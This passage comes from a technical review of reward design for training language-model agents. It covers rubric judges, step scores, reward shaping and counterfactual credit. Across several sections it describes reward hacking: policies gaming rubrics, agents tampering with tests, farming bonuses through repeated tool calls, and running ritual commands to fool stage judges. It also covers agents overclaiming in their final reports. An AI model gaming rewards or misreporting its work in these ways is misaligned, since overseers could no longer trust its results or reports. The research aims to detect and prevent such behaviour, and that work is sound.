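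Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell slightly. Answers became longer and made more incorrect claims. This is a correlation, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent the decline.

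### Rubric Dropout

If a rubric never changes, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the shortcut less reliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. All the runs in a group must be scored on the same remaining criteria for their scores to be comparable. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging cost.

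GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to questions outside the training set. Without dropout, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

On science questions, the stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model an average score over steps 400 to 600 of 50.4% without dropout, 56.8% when 30% of the criteria were dropped and 57.4% when 50% were dropped. On medical questions the same model gained less, rising from 28.2% without dropout to 29.2% at 30% and 30.1% at 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that dropping 30% to 50% works best. A test of five rates on the medical questions supports this only roughly, because dropping 40% did slightly worse than dropping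 20%, and dropping 60% did worse than dropping nothing.

Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since nearly every result comes from a single training run. The one exception is 50% dropout in the medical setting with a 4-billion-parameter model, where two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The seven-point gain on science is much harder to explain by chance.

Rubric Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. The peaks were about equal, so a developer who can afford a strong judge could get a similar result by stopping training at the peak. The training judge also keeps making the same mistakes. On medical questions, the criteria it credited but the stronger judge rejected made up 37.2% of all criteria with 50% dropout, compared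 with 40.4% without.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method too. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group together, which improved results further in most comparisons. Dropping criteria can't make up for a missing one, which is the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fill such gaps before training by simulating a policy that games the rubric.

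Agents face another risk if the criterion about leaving tests intact drops out of the export rubric, because tampering with tests then goes unpenalised at that step. Yang and colleagues mention protecting some criteria from dropout but didn't test it. Like Mahmoud and Wang and their colleagues, they trained models to write single answers, so these experiments don't show whether the results hold for long runs with tools.

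In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) change the rubric in the opposite direction. They begin with one criterion and add another every 100 steps, giving the newest half the total weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares two answers at a time on one criterion, and an answer's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In story writing, a model trained on a fixed rubric levelled off at winning 55% to 65% of comparisons with the original model, while one trained on the growing rubric reached about 75%. People preferred the latter's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. None of the other training experiments here checked results with human readers. The method requires a lot of judging, with 120 comparisons per criterion for a group of 16 answers.

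### Which errors each kind of scoring invites

An overall score depends on the judge's general impression, so length, confident tone and self-praise can all raise it. For judges scoring whole runs, *BabelJudge* (2026) also lists a preference for longer runs and a failure to notice calls to nonexistent tools or calls with the wrong arguments. But an overall judge can penalise a fault that nobody thought to include in a rubric.

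An itemised rubric shows the reasons for a score and lets a developer correct a bad criterion. But it also gives the policy a list of things to add to its output, and the judge may accept a mention of the right topic as proof that a criterion is met. If the judge grades all the criteria in one call, a good impression from one may also raise its marks for the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately for this reason, although this takes many more calls.

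The halo effect may be smaller in models than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how closely a judge's marks for different qualities of an essay moved together. The median for model judges was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59.

The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment reversed its preference when the rubric was removed, so it makes sense to train on one kind of score and check the model with the other. An overall judgment by a stronger judge, kept out of the reward, can show that a policy is satisfying the rubric by writing worse answers.

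### When the judge reads the agent's own account

An agent usually ends a run with a message summarising what it did. A judge that reads only this message can't detect anything the message leaves out. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with 100 correct runs at a simulated customer-service desk and 300 copies with one fault added to each. In 200 of the copies, the final reply was identical to the original. One such fault was issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

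A 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the corresponding correct runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

The step-checking judge was still bad at checking the agent's reply. Mohammadi had added a false promise or claim to 50 of the faulty runs, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a nonexistent subscription. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A larger model might do better, but showing a judge the actions doesn't guarantee that it will compare them with the agent's claims.

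*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a similar weakness on tau2-bench, another customer-service benchmark. Five judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to distinguish runs that succeeded from runs that only appeared to. Even with the full task specification, no judge had more than a 0.65 probability of ranking a successful run above an apparently successful one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The judges took long, complicated sequences of tool calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed the records.

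Giving the judge the whole run also exposes it to the agent's reasoning, which may lead it to rate bad work as good. Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judge only the patch for this reason. That works for a bug fix because the patch is the work itself, but the judge doesn't see anything else the agent did along the way, such as deleting customer data.

A safer approach is to have a program record the facts and ask the judge to compare them with the agent's claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a program records which files the agent opened during a review. The judge sees only this record and the agent's report, and decides whether the agent claimed to have read files it hadn't. For the export bug, a program could record whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit, and the judge could compare that record with the agent's final claim that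 all tests pass. This works only for claims that a program can verify from the logs. The judge would still have to rely on its own opinion to decide, for example, whether the agent understood the cause of the bug.

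## Scoring the steps along the way

The process term, which scores the steps of a run, costs money and gives the policy more to exploit, so a designer should first check whether step scores would add any signal.

### When a step score adds signal

Li and Shi answer this with the variance of the scores within a group, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean. A group with zero variance produces no update in GRPO. Suppose a run's reward is its outcome O plus its step score Φ, multiplied by a weight β:

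R = O + βΦ

The variance of a sum equals the two separate variances plus twice the covariance, which measures whether the two quantities rise and fall together. So:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

If all the runs fail, or all succeed, O is the same for every run, so Var(O) and Cov(O, Φ) are both 0 and only β²Var(Φ) remains. The update then comes entirely from differences in the runs' step scores. If every failed run got equally far, Φ is constant too and the group produces no update.

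In mixed groups, a negative covariance between O and Φ can weaken or reverse the outcome signal. Suppose two runs pass with untidy steps and two fail with tidy ones, so that O is 1, 1, 0, 0 and Φ is 0, 0, 1, 1. With β = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the variance falls from 0.25 for the outcome alone to 0.0625. With β = 1, all four rewards equal 1 and the update disappears, and with any larger β, the update reinforces the failures.

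Variance therefore determines whether a group produces an update, but not whether the update is a good one, since even random step scores have variance. Li and Shi also require the step score to rise as the agent gets closer to solving the task. Scores for general good habits, such as reading a file before changing it, don't meet this requirement. Li and Shi report that once a policy has mastered the task, training tends to over-optimise such habits and performance stops improving.

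Li and Shi tested the idea on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Lean also reports how many goals remain to be proved, and the agent earned credit each time that number fell. Without the credit, about 16 of 40 updates were wasted on groups in which every attempt failed, but with it none were. With the credit, a 4-billion-parameter model reached a 90% success rate after 4.4 updates on average, compared with 7.0 for outcome-only training. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 5.4 and 8.5, and three of the five outcome-only runs became unstable and had to stop. A more cautious optimiser kept outcome-only training stable but needed 19.2 updates. Li and Shi had seen much larger speed-ups in single pilot runs, but these disappeared when they repeated the runs with different random seeds.

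The same approach failed on software repair, where the step score was the fraction of hidden tests that passed. No run passed any of them, so Φ never varied. A designer can check for this problem with little compute by running the untrained model several times on each task and seeing whether Φ differs between runs.

### Whether outcome-only training already scores steps

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that ordinary GRPO already gives credit to steps. When several runs begin with the same tokens, the update adds up their advantages on those tokens, so it reinforces the shared opening according to the average result of the runs that contain it. They prove that this is equivalent to giving each shared opening its own reward, estimated from the outcomes.

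Sullivan and Koller give an example of six runs with rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The runs that scored 1, 0 and 0 share an opening. Their average, 0.33, is below the group's average of 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22, although it led to the best run in the group. The update also discourages the opening three times, once for each run that contains it, which Sullivan and Koller consider a flaw. Dividing the update on each token by the number of runs that share it gave better results than standard GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons.

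They also measured how often runs share openings, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Of 6,700 groups of six runs, only 12 had no overlap, but a group counts as overlapping even if just two runs share a few words. The proof also assumes that the trainer updates the model only once on each batch of runs.

Sullivan and Koller's result is a weaker argument against step scores for long agent tasks that the model nearly always fails than for short tasks it sometimes solves. Two runs share nothing after the first token where they differ, so if they diverge in the first turn, the steps in the next sixty turns get no separate credit. The implicit step rewards also come entirely from outcomes. If every run in a group fails, every shared opening has the same average as the whole group, and its reward is 0. So outcome-only GRPO can't provide a signal in the groups that need one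 under Li and Shi's condition.

### A judge, a learned model or a checked goal

Zhang counts 56 methods for dividing up credit published between January 2024 and July 2026. In the simplest, a model judge scores each turn based on the history so far, the agent's action and the tool's response. This needs no extra training, but it brings the judge's biases into every score. It also requires many verdicts, such as 2,048 for a group of 32 runs with 64 turns each.

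A process reward model is trained to divide a run into steps and give each one a reward. Developers train it on examples of good and bad steps. People can label these examples, but that is slow and expensive. A program can also label a step by restarting the policy from it many times and using the share of continuations that succeed as the label. With ten continuations for each of 64 turns, labelling one run takes 640 partial runs.

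Sullivan and Koller describe trained process reward models as particularly easy to hack, and few developers use them for reinforcement learning. According to Li and Shi, DeepSeek abandoned them when training its R1 reasoning model because it considered them "inevitably" hackable. Li, Zeng and colleagues write in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* that estimated step scores introduce systematic errors, while repeated sampling takes too much computation. Their method trains only on decision points that it has verified to be critical.

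Checking whether the agent met a stage goal replaces the opinion with a test. *WEFT* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, divides a task into small subtasks in a fixed order, each with its own verifier. At each subtask, the policy makes several attempts from the same saved state, and the verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0. The method then continues from a randomly chosen successful attempt, or from a failed one if none succeeded. Because all the attempts in a group start from the same state, an early mistake can't make a good later step look bad.

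WEFT also uses simple programs to flag turns that repeat an action without making progress or that contain malformed tool calls. A flagged turn loses any positive advantage but keeps a negative one, so training on it can only discourage the behaviour. The main limitation is that somebody has to divide the task and write the verifiers in advance. This is easy for a list of office tasks but harder for debugging, because nobody knows which steps the repair needs until they have found the fault.

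### Testing whether a step changed the result

A judge or a stage goal can reward a sensible step that made no difference. Reading the export module's documentation is good practice, but the agent might have fixed the bug without it. Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened if the agent had skipped the step or done something else.

*TrajEvolve* (2026) removes a step from a successful run and replays the rest. In one run of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the agent had to clean a knife and put it in the right place. On the way, it visited two places and opened something at each. The replay still succeeded without either visit, and each opening depended on the visit before it, so all four actions earned no credit. But without the visit to the countertop, the agent could not take, clean or place the knife.

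This test can miss a useful step when the agent does it twice. If the agent reproduces the export bug twice, removing either attempt on its own doesn't change the result, so both look redundant, although the agent may have needed one of them. The test also can't be used on failed runs, because it checks whether a successful run still succeeds without a given step. TrajEvolve therefore uses the labels from successful runs to train a second model, which looks for the first mistake in failed runs.

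*TACO* (2026) avoids replays by comparing the agent's answers before and after a tool call. The value of the call is the later answer's score minus the earlier one's. With 0-or-1 scores, the value is +1 if the call turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The method works only when the agent can commit to an answer before the call. It also gives 0 to a call that finds half of the necessary information.

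*TAPO* (2026) compares runs within the same group. If a failed run contains a search that closely matches one in a successful run, the method removes some of the blame that step would otherwise receive. This needs no extra runs or judges, but it assumes that the search is equally valuable in both runs. That assumption fails if, for example, the agent in one run makes the search after it has already found the answer.

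The most thorough version, CVT-RL, appeared in June 2026. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026) reported an average success rate of 78.9% across question answering, two simulated environments, and web and tool tasks, compared with 75.4% for a baseline with access to the same counterfactual information. The measured rate of reward hacking fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. A revised version, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), renames the method PCCC-RL and reports new experiments.

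In the revised version, the agent answers questions that require evidence from several passages. For example, a question might ask where a museum's founder was born, with one passage naming the founder and another giving her birthplace. To evaluate a chosen decision, such as a search, the method restores the tools to their state just before that decision. It then runs one branch with the agent's actual action and another with an alternative, and the same frozen copy of the policy finishes both. A branch scores 1 only if the answer is correct and the agent cites all the necessary evidence. The difference between the two scores, D, estimates the decision's value.

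The program has to choose the alternative action using only the history. If the choice also depended on the agent's action, the program could pair a bad action with an even worse alternative, and the update would reinforce the bad action.

Replaying every decision would be too expensive, so a second model predicts each decision's credit, d, and the method replays only a random sample. If it replays a decision with probability q, the estimated credit is:

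- d, if there was no replay
- d + (D − d) ÷ q, if there was

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true difference is always 1, and the method replays a quarter of such decisions. The estimate is 0.2 for the decisions it doesn't replay and 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.4 for those it does. These estimates average 1, which shows that the average is right even when the prediction is wrong. But individual estimates can be far off, and Meng and colleagues warn that a few large corrections can dominate an update.

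A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with eight random seeds, gave correct and fully supported answers to 56.71% of the questions in HotpotQA and 36.82% in MuSiQue, two sets of questions that need several linked facts. Outcome-only GRPO reached 49.30% and 29.50%. A fairer baseline, which could also replay decisions but used the results without the correction, scored 4.19 and 3.86 points below the full method.

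The benefit built up slowly. After a single update from the same starting point, the corrected method led by only 0.12 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. It used about twice as much computing as outcome-only training for the same amount of ordinary training data. With more computing, two rival methods overtook it on MuSiQue. Wrong verdicts were more damaging. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the MuSiQue score fell to 30.21%, close to the uncorrected baseline's score under the same corruption.

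Replay also requires restoring the environment exactly. This is feasible for the export bug, by saving the sandbox before each decision, but not for Li and Shi's phone calls, because nobody can return a bank employee to the state they were in before the agent spoke.

### Why a loop should earn nothing

A bonus for a useful step can go wrong if the agent can earn it more than once. In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student project, Srinivasan trained a small network to answer arithmetic and look-up questions. At each step the network could think, use a calculator, retrieve a fact or answer, with at most ten steps per run. A correct answer earned 1, and each step subtracted 0.01. One version of the reward also added 0.1 for each call to a tool that suited the question, to teach the network to choose the right tool.

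The network could repeat the same call. With a correct answer, one useful call earned 1 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 1.08, while eight earned 1 + 0.8 − 0.09 = 1.71. After training, the network averaged 8.1 calls per run, compared with 1.3 under the outcome-only reward. It still answered 98% of the questions correctly, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, it scored 0.17, compared with 0.87 for the outcome-only version. The network had only about 6,000 parameters and was not a language model, but this reward would favour repeated calls for any policy.

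Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already worked out which bonuses are safe. They proved that a designer can add the following reward to every step without changing which policy is best:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state of the task before the action and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ gives each state a number, such as the fraction of the work completed. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent receives a reward when the potential increases and a penalty when it decreases.

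Suppose γ = 1 and the agent goes from state A to state B and back. It earns Φ(B) − Φ(A) on the way out and Φ(A) − Φ(B) on the way back, for a total of 0. The terms also cancel in a loop of any length, because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If γ is less than 1, a loop of n steps that starts and ends at s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s) in total, which is a small loss when the potential is positive.

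Srinivasan's bonus could follow this rule if Φ were 0 until the agent has the information it needs and 0.1 afterwards. The first useful call would raise Φ to 0.1 and earn 0.1. The next seven would leave Φ unchanged and earn nothing, but each would still incur a penalty of 0.01.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures to bonuses that did not follow the formula. In one early experiment, researchers rewarded an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded whenever it moved towards the goal and was not penalized for moving away.

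For a run that ends, the theorem's guarantee requires the potential of the final state to be 0. With γ = 1, the bonuses in any run then add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every run of a task. If GRPO receives only one total per run, adding the same number to every total leaves the advantages unchanged, so the bonus is safe but has no effect. If the final potential isn't set to 0, failed runs get credit for how far they got, so their scores differ, but the guarantee no longer holds. A policy might then stop at 90% completion, which it can reach reliably, instead of risking that progress to finish the task.

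A potential is useful in GRPO only if it gives credit to individual steps instead of the total. Li and Shi do this by attaching credit to the tokens of the action that earned it and normalising it separately from the outcome. Training then no longer maximises the simple total in the theorem, so the proof doesn't fully cover it. They use the theorem to identify which step scores are safe and the variance condition to identify which are useful.

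The number of completed subgoals is a natural potential, but subgoals can depend on one another. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training visual agents, counts a subgoal only while all the subgoals it depends on still hold. Suppose an agent copies a figure into a record, and five later subgoals rely on that record. If the agent then corrupts the record, a plain count removes credit for only one subgoal, while ViStep-RL removes credit for all six because the later results no longer have a valid source.

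### Adding the step scores or taking the lowest

Many designers add the step scores together. If the scores are positive, this rewards long runs. Suppose an agent fixes the export bug in three steps that a judge scores at 0.8 each, for a total of 2.4. It can raise the total to 5.4 by adding five harmless steps worth 0.6 each, such as restating the plan or listing the same folder. If all the scores are negative, the agent does best by stopping early.

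Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7. If the agent adds ten easy steps that score 0.9 each, the average rises to about 0.85, even though the bad step is still there.

According to Li and Shi, *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that adding up the scores of a process reward model often makes training collapse. The paper proposes taking the minimum instead. The three-step run above then scores at most 0.3 whatever the agent adds, because a new step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The agent can improve the score only by repairing the worst step. This suits mathematical reasoning, where one invalid step usually ruins the proof.

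The minimum step score is less suitable for agents, which often learn by making mistakes. An agent that edits the wrong file, notices and undoes the change gets the same score as one that leaves the wrong edit in place. A single error by the judge can decide the whole score. If a judge marks 2% of sound steps as wrong, a flawless run of 64 steps has a 73% chance of at least one false alarm. Every extra step adds another chance of a low score, so the policy may learn to skip useful checks or squeeze several actions into one command. Taking the minimum over a handful of checked stages would reduce both the effect of judge errors and the incentive to take fewer steps, but would give less detailed credit.

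### Step scores that help early and hurt later

An experiment on editing film trailers compares training with and without step scores, using the same model and tasks. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 of them and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. The tasks are of four types:

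- Content Selection: choose the shots that belong in the trailer.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: decide where each clip starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add sound and transitions to produce the finished edit.

Fine Cut is by far the longest. The untrained model took 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

The outcome score compares the result with the real trailer, asks a judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to grade it, or combines the two. For the step scores, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn three times, and Zhao and colleagues averaged its verdicts. They then calculated the advantage of each turn as:

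turn's advantage = run's outcome advantage + λ × turn's process advantage

The process advantage compares a turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in the other runs of the group. One version kept its weight λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The other lowered λ from 0.5 to 0 between updates 20 and 30, so the last 20 updates used only the outcome. The table shows the results on the test tasks.

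| Training | Fine Cut score | Score on all tasks | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the process score kept rising while the outcome score fell after update 30. The judge rewarded the agent for looking at the footage, reasoning at length and correcting itself, so the agent learned to do more of all three. It made more than three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only model and often ran out of budget before it delivered anything. These habits aren't bad in themselves. With the decaying weight, the agent still saw 130 images per run, compared with 144 with the fixed weight, but it usually finished its work.

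Step scores helped most on Fine Cut, the longest task type, where even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training. On the three shorter types, the fixed weight did worse than outcome-only training, and the decaying weight did about as well, averaging 0.568 against 0.559. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long runs mix more good and bad turns, which a single score can't separate. Their process judge rated 36% of the untrained model's turns in Fine Cut bad and 17% good. In the other task types, it rated 9% to 12% bad and 43% to 55% good.

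The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because the test set has only 26 Fine Cut tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested each model four times, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Fine Cut is also the only task type whose outcome score comes entirely from a judge's opinion. Both judges are Gemini models, so the training judge may have taught the agent some preferences that the other judge shares.

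The timing of the decay came from observing how the fixed-weight version failed. Another task would need a different schedule, which a developer would have to find by comparing the process and outcome scores during training. If the process score rises while the outcome score stalls, that is a clear sign to reduce the process score's weight.

Zhao and colleagues also tried an even finer signal, on every token, but it worked worse than one number per run. A frozen copy of the original model saw extra information, and the trained model learned to imitate its choice of each token. When the copy saw the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, slightly below that of the untrained model. When it saw suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044 and the agent mostly stopped reasoning.

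### Scoring stages without rewarding tidy failures

Comparing same-numbered turns, as the video-editing experiment did, can match steps from different stages of the work. At turn 12, one run may be reproducing the bug while another is already testing a fix. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) instead compares steps from the same stage, and uses the step scores only in groups where the outcome provides a poor signal.

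The agent first explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as finding the cause, fixing it and verifying the fix. After the agent carries out the plan, a language model turns it into a formal list of stages, each with conditions that must hold when the stage ends, and assigns every step of the run to a stage. Lean or Python programs check the conditions they can decide, and a model judge decides the rest.

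Each step then receives a reward with up to three parts:

- α is 1 if the whole run passes and −1 if it fails.
- β is 1 if the stage met its conditions and −1 if it did not.
- γ is −1 if a program flags the tool call and 0 otherwise. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in the shaping formula.)

The programs that set γ look for ritual behaviour, such as repeating the same command several times or running commands that do nothing. For a step that isn't flagged, the reward is:

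- α + 0.5β, if the run passes
- α + 0.2β, if the run fails

A flagged step gets this value or −1, whichever is lower. The table gives every case.

| Run | Stage conditions | Reward for a normal step | Reward for a flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Passes | not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A step in a failed run earns at most −0.8, while a normal step in a passing run earns at least 0.5. Good stages can therefore never make a failed run look better than a successful one. Adding extra stages doesn't help either, because the reward doesn't add the stages together. Only a flagged step in a passing run, which earns −1, ranks below a good step in a failed run.

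These rewards apply only if none of the runs in a group pass or at least 75% do. In all other groups, every step gets α. The logic is the same as in Li and Shi's condition, but the 75% threshold is looser because outcomes still differ in a group where a quarter of the runs fail.

The advantage compares a step with all the steps in the same stage across the group. Suppose each of 32 runs has one step in the repair stage. Twelve runs pass with a good repair stage, 12 pass with a bad one, four fail with a good one and four fail with a bad one. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.97. In passing runs, a good stage gets an advantage of about +1.03 and a bad stage gets 0. In failed runs, the advantages are about −1.34 for a good stage and −1.75 for a bad one. The update therefore reinforces good repairs in passing runs and ignores bad repairs in runs that passed anyway.

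When every run in a group fails, GRPO's normalisation cancels the small weight of 0.2, so the stage verdicts alone determine the update. Since a model judge makes some of those verdicts, training can reward the policy for misleading the judge. For instance, if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest, the agent can try to pass it by running the same test several times without changing anything.

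The flags exist to stop this. Wang and colleagues tested them by training Qwen3.5-9B for 30 steps on software tasks, with and without flags, and evaluating it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The model solved 56.0% of the tasks with flags and 49.4% without. Without flags, repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the original model, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the version with flags. With flags, repeated commands almost disappeared. Because a flag can only lower a reward, the agent can't collect flags to raise its score, as it could with bonuses. But the formula has a gap, since it adds no penalty for a flagged call in a bad stage of a failed run.

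Before any training, the model solved 44.0% of the tasks with a plan and 42.4% without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the same 30-step experiment, outcome-only GRPO improved for 15 steps and then fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while the version with stage rewards kept improving. On command-line tasks, the stage-reward version also stayed ahead throughout 80 steps of training. These comparisons are more informative than the headline results, which compare the fully trained models with their starting points and so include the effect of ordinary outcome training. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 16.1% to 29.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 27-billion-parameter model, which started much stronger, rose from 83.0% to 84.2% and from 69.6% to 77.3% on the same benchmarks.

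Stage scores can reveal progress before the outcome score does. Wang and colleagues used the reward to score the larger model's attempts at one Terminal-Bench task from four points in its training. The first three attempts failed, so each got an outcome score of −1. The model met the conditions in 2 of 8 stages before training, 4 of 7 after 40 training steps and 5 of 6 after 80. After 120 steps, it met the conditions in all five stages and passed.

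## Scoring whether the agent uses the information in its context

An agent can open the right document and still answer from memory. Suppose the agent working on the export bug reads the bug report, ignores its remark about the empty final column, and guesses a common fix that happens to work. The outcome term can't detect the lucky guess, and a process score may miss it too, because the agent did read the report.

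In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured whether a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers medical questions supports its claims with the evidence it cites. The agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, then writes an evidence summary with numbered citations and an answer. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims in the summary that were uncited or not supported by their citations rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A model judged the claims, and physicians who checked 300 of them agreed with its judgments 91% of the time.

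Chen, Zhang and Cai also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. The agent trained only on outcomes lost 5 points of accuracy, while a version trained to support its claims lost 17. The first agent therefore didn't need the retrieved passages for most of the questions it got right.

Requiring an agent to use its tools doesn't ensure that it uses the information they return. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training open models, gives a search agent positive reward only if it makes at least two successful tool calls. It acknowledges that the agent can still make two searches just to meet the requirement and then give a memorised answer.

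### LongRLVR: rewarding the model for finding evidence

*LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, ICLR 2026) argues that rewarding the final answer teaches a model very little about finding evidence. The paper studies models that read one long document in a single pass, without tools. A program splits the document into numbered chunks, and the model lists the chunks it needs before it answers.

Their argument assumes that the expected reward for an answer depends only on which of the essential chunks the model listed, and that listing more of them never lowers it. Suppose the model lists essential chunk j with probability p. The gradient, which is the strength of the push that training gives towards listing that chunk, then has an upper limit:

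gradient ≤ p(1 − p) × δ × Pr(the model also lists the chunks that make j useful)

Here δ is the most that chunk j can add to the expected reward. Suppose a question needs four chunks, the model lists each with probability 0.1, and it answers correctly, earning a reward of 1, exactly when it lists all four. The gradient for each chunk is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.00009. Rewarding the model with an extra 0.25 for each essential chunk it lists adds 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0225 to that gradient, which is 250 times as much, because the extra reward doesn't depend on listing the other three chunks.

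The mathematics is sound, but it rests on a strong assumption. If each chunk is useful on its own, the gradient doesn't vanish. The model also reads the whole document before answering, so the chunks it lists may not be the ones it uses. The proof for GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives rare successes more weight. In the experiments, outcome-only training soon stopped improving the share of essential chunks that the model listed, and accuracy levelled off too. This fits the argument but doesn't prove that a vanishing gradient was the cause.

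The simplest reward would be recall, the share of essential chunks that the model listed, but a model could get full recall by listing every chunk. A similar reward failed this way in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a paper on training agents to use chemistry tools. The reward counted how many of the necessary tool calls the agent made and did not penalize extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were enough, and in 97% of runs it used up its budget without answering. Adding precision, the share of calls that were necessary, fixed the problem.

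Chen, Shieh and Bing also combine precision (P) and recall (R), but give recall more weight:

F = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

total reward = A + 0.1F + 0.9AF

A is the reward for the answer. The table shows what a model would earn on a question with four essential chunks in a 64-chunk document, if A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Chunks listed | F | Reward if the answer is correct | Reward if it is wrong |
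|---|---|---|---|
| The four essential chunks | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.100 |
| Three of the four | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.079 |
| All four and four irrelevant ones | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.083 |
| All 64 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.025 |
| Only irrelevant chunks | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

Listing every chunk earns little reward, but adding four irrelevant chunks lowers the reward less than missing one essential chunk. When it is unclear which chunks are essential, listing a few extra is therefore the better strategy. A correct answer from memory still earns at least 1, which is ten times the reward for a wrong answer with perfect evidence.

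The method requires labels identifying the essential chunks for every training question. Chen, Shieh and Bing used Qwen3-235B to write the questions and label the chunks each one required. They used the same model to grade the results and kept 46,000 questions. The labels are therefore one model's estimate of which evidence is necessary.

The table compares accuracy on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about realistic long documents, and RULER-QA, a synthetic test of combining facts.

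| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Outcome-only | LongRLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LongBench v2 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| | RULER-QA | 62.8 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | LongBench v2 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| | RULER-QA | 65.0 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| | RULER-QA | 75.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |

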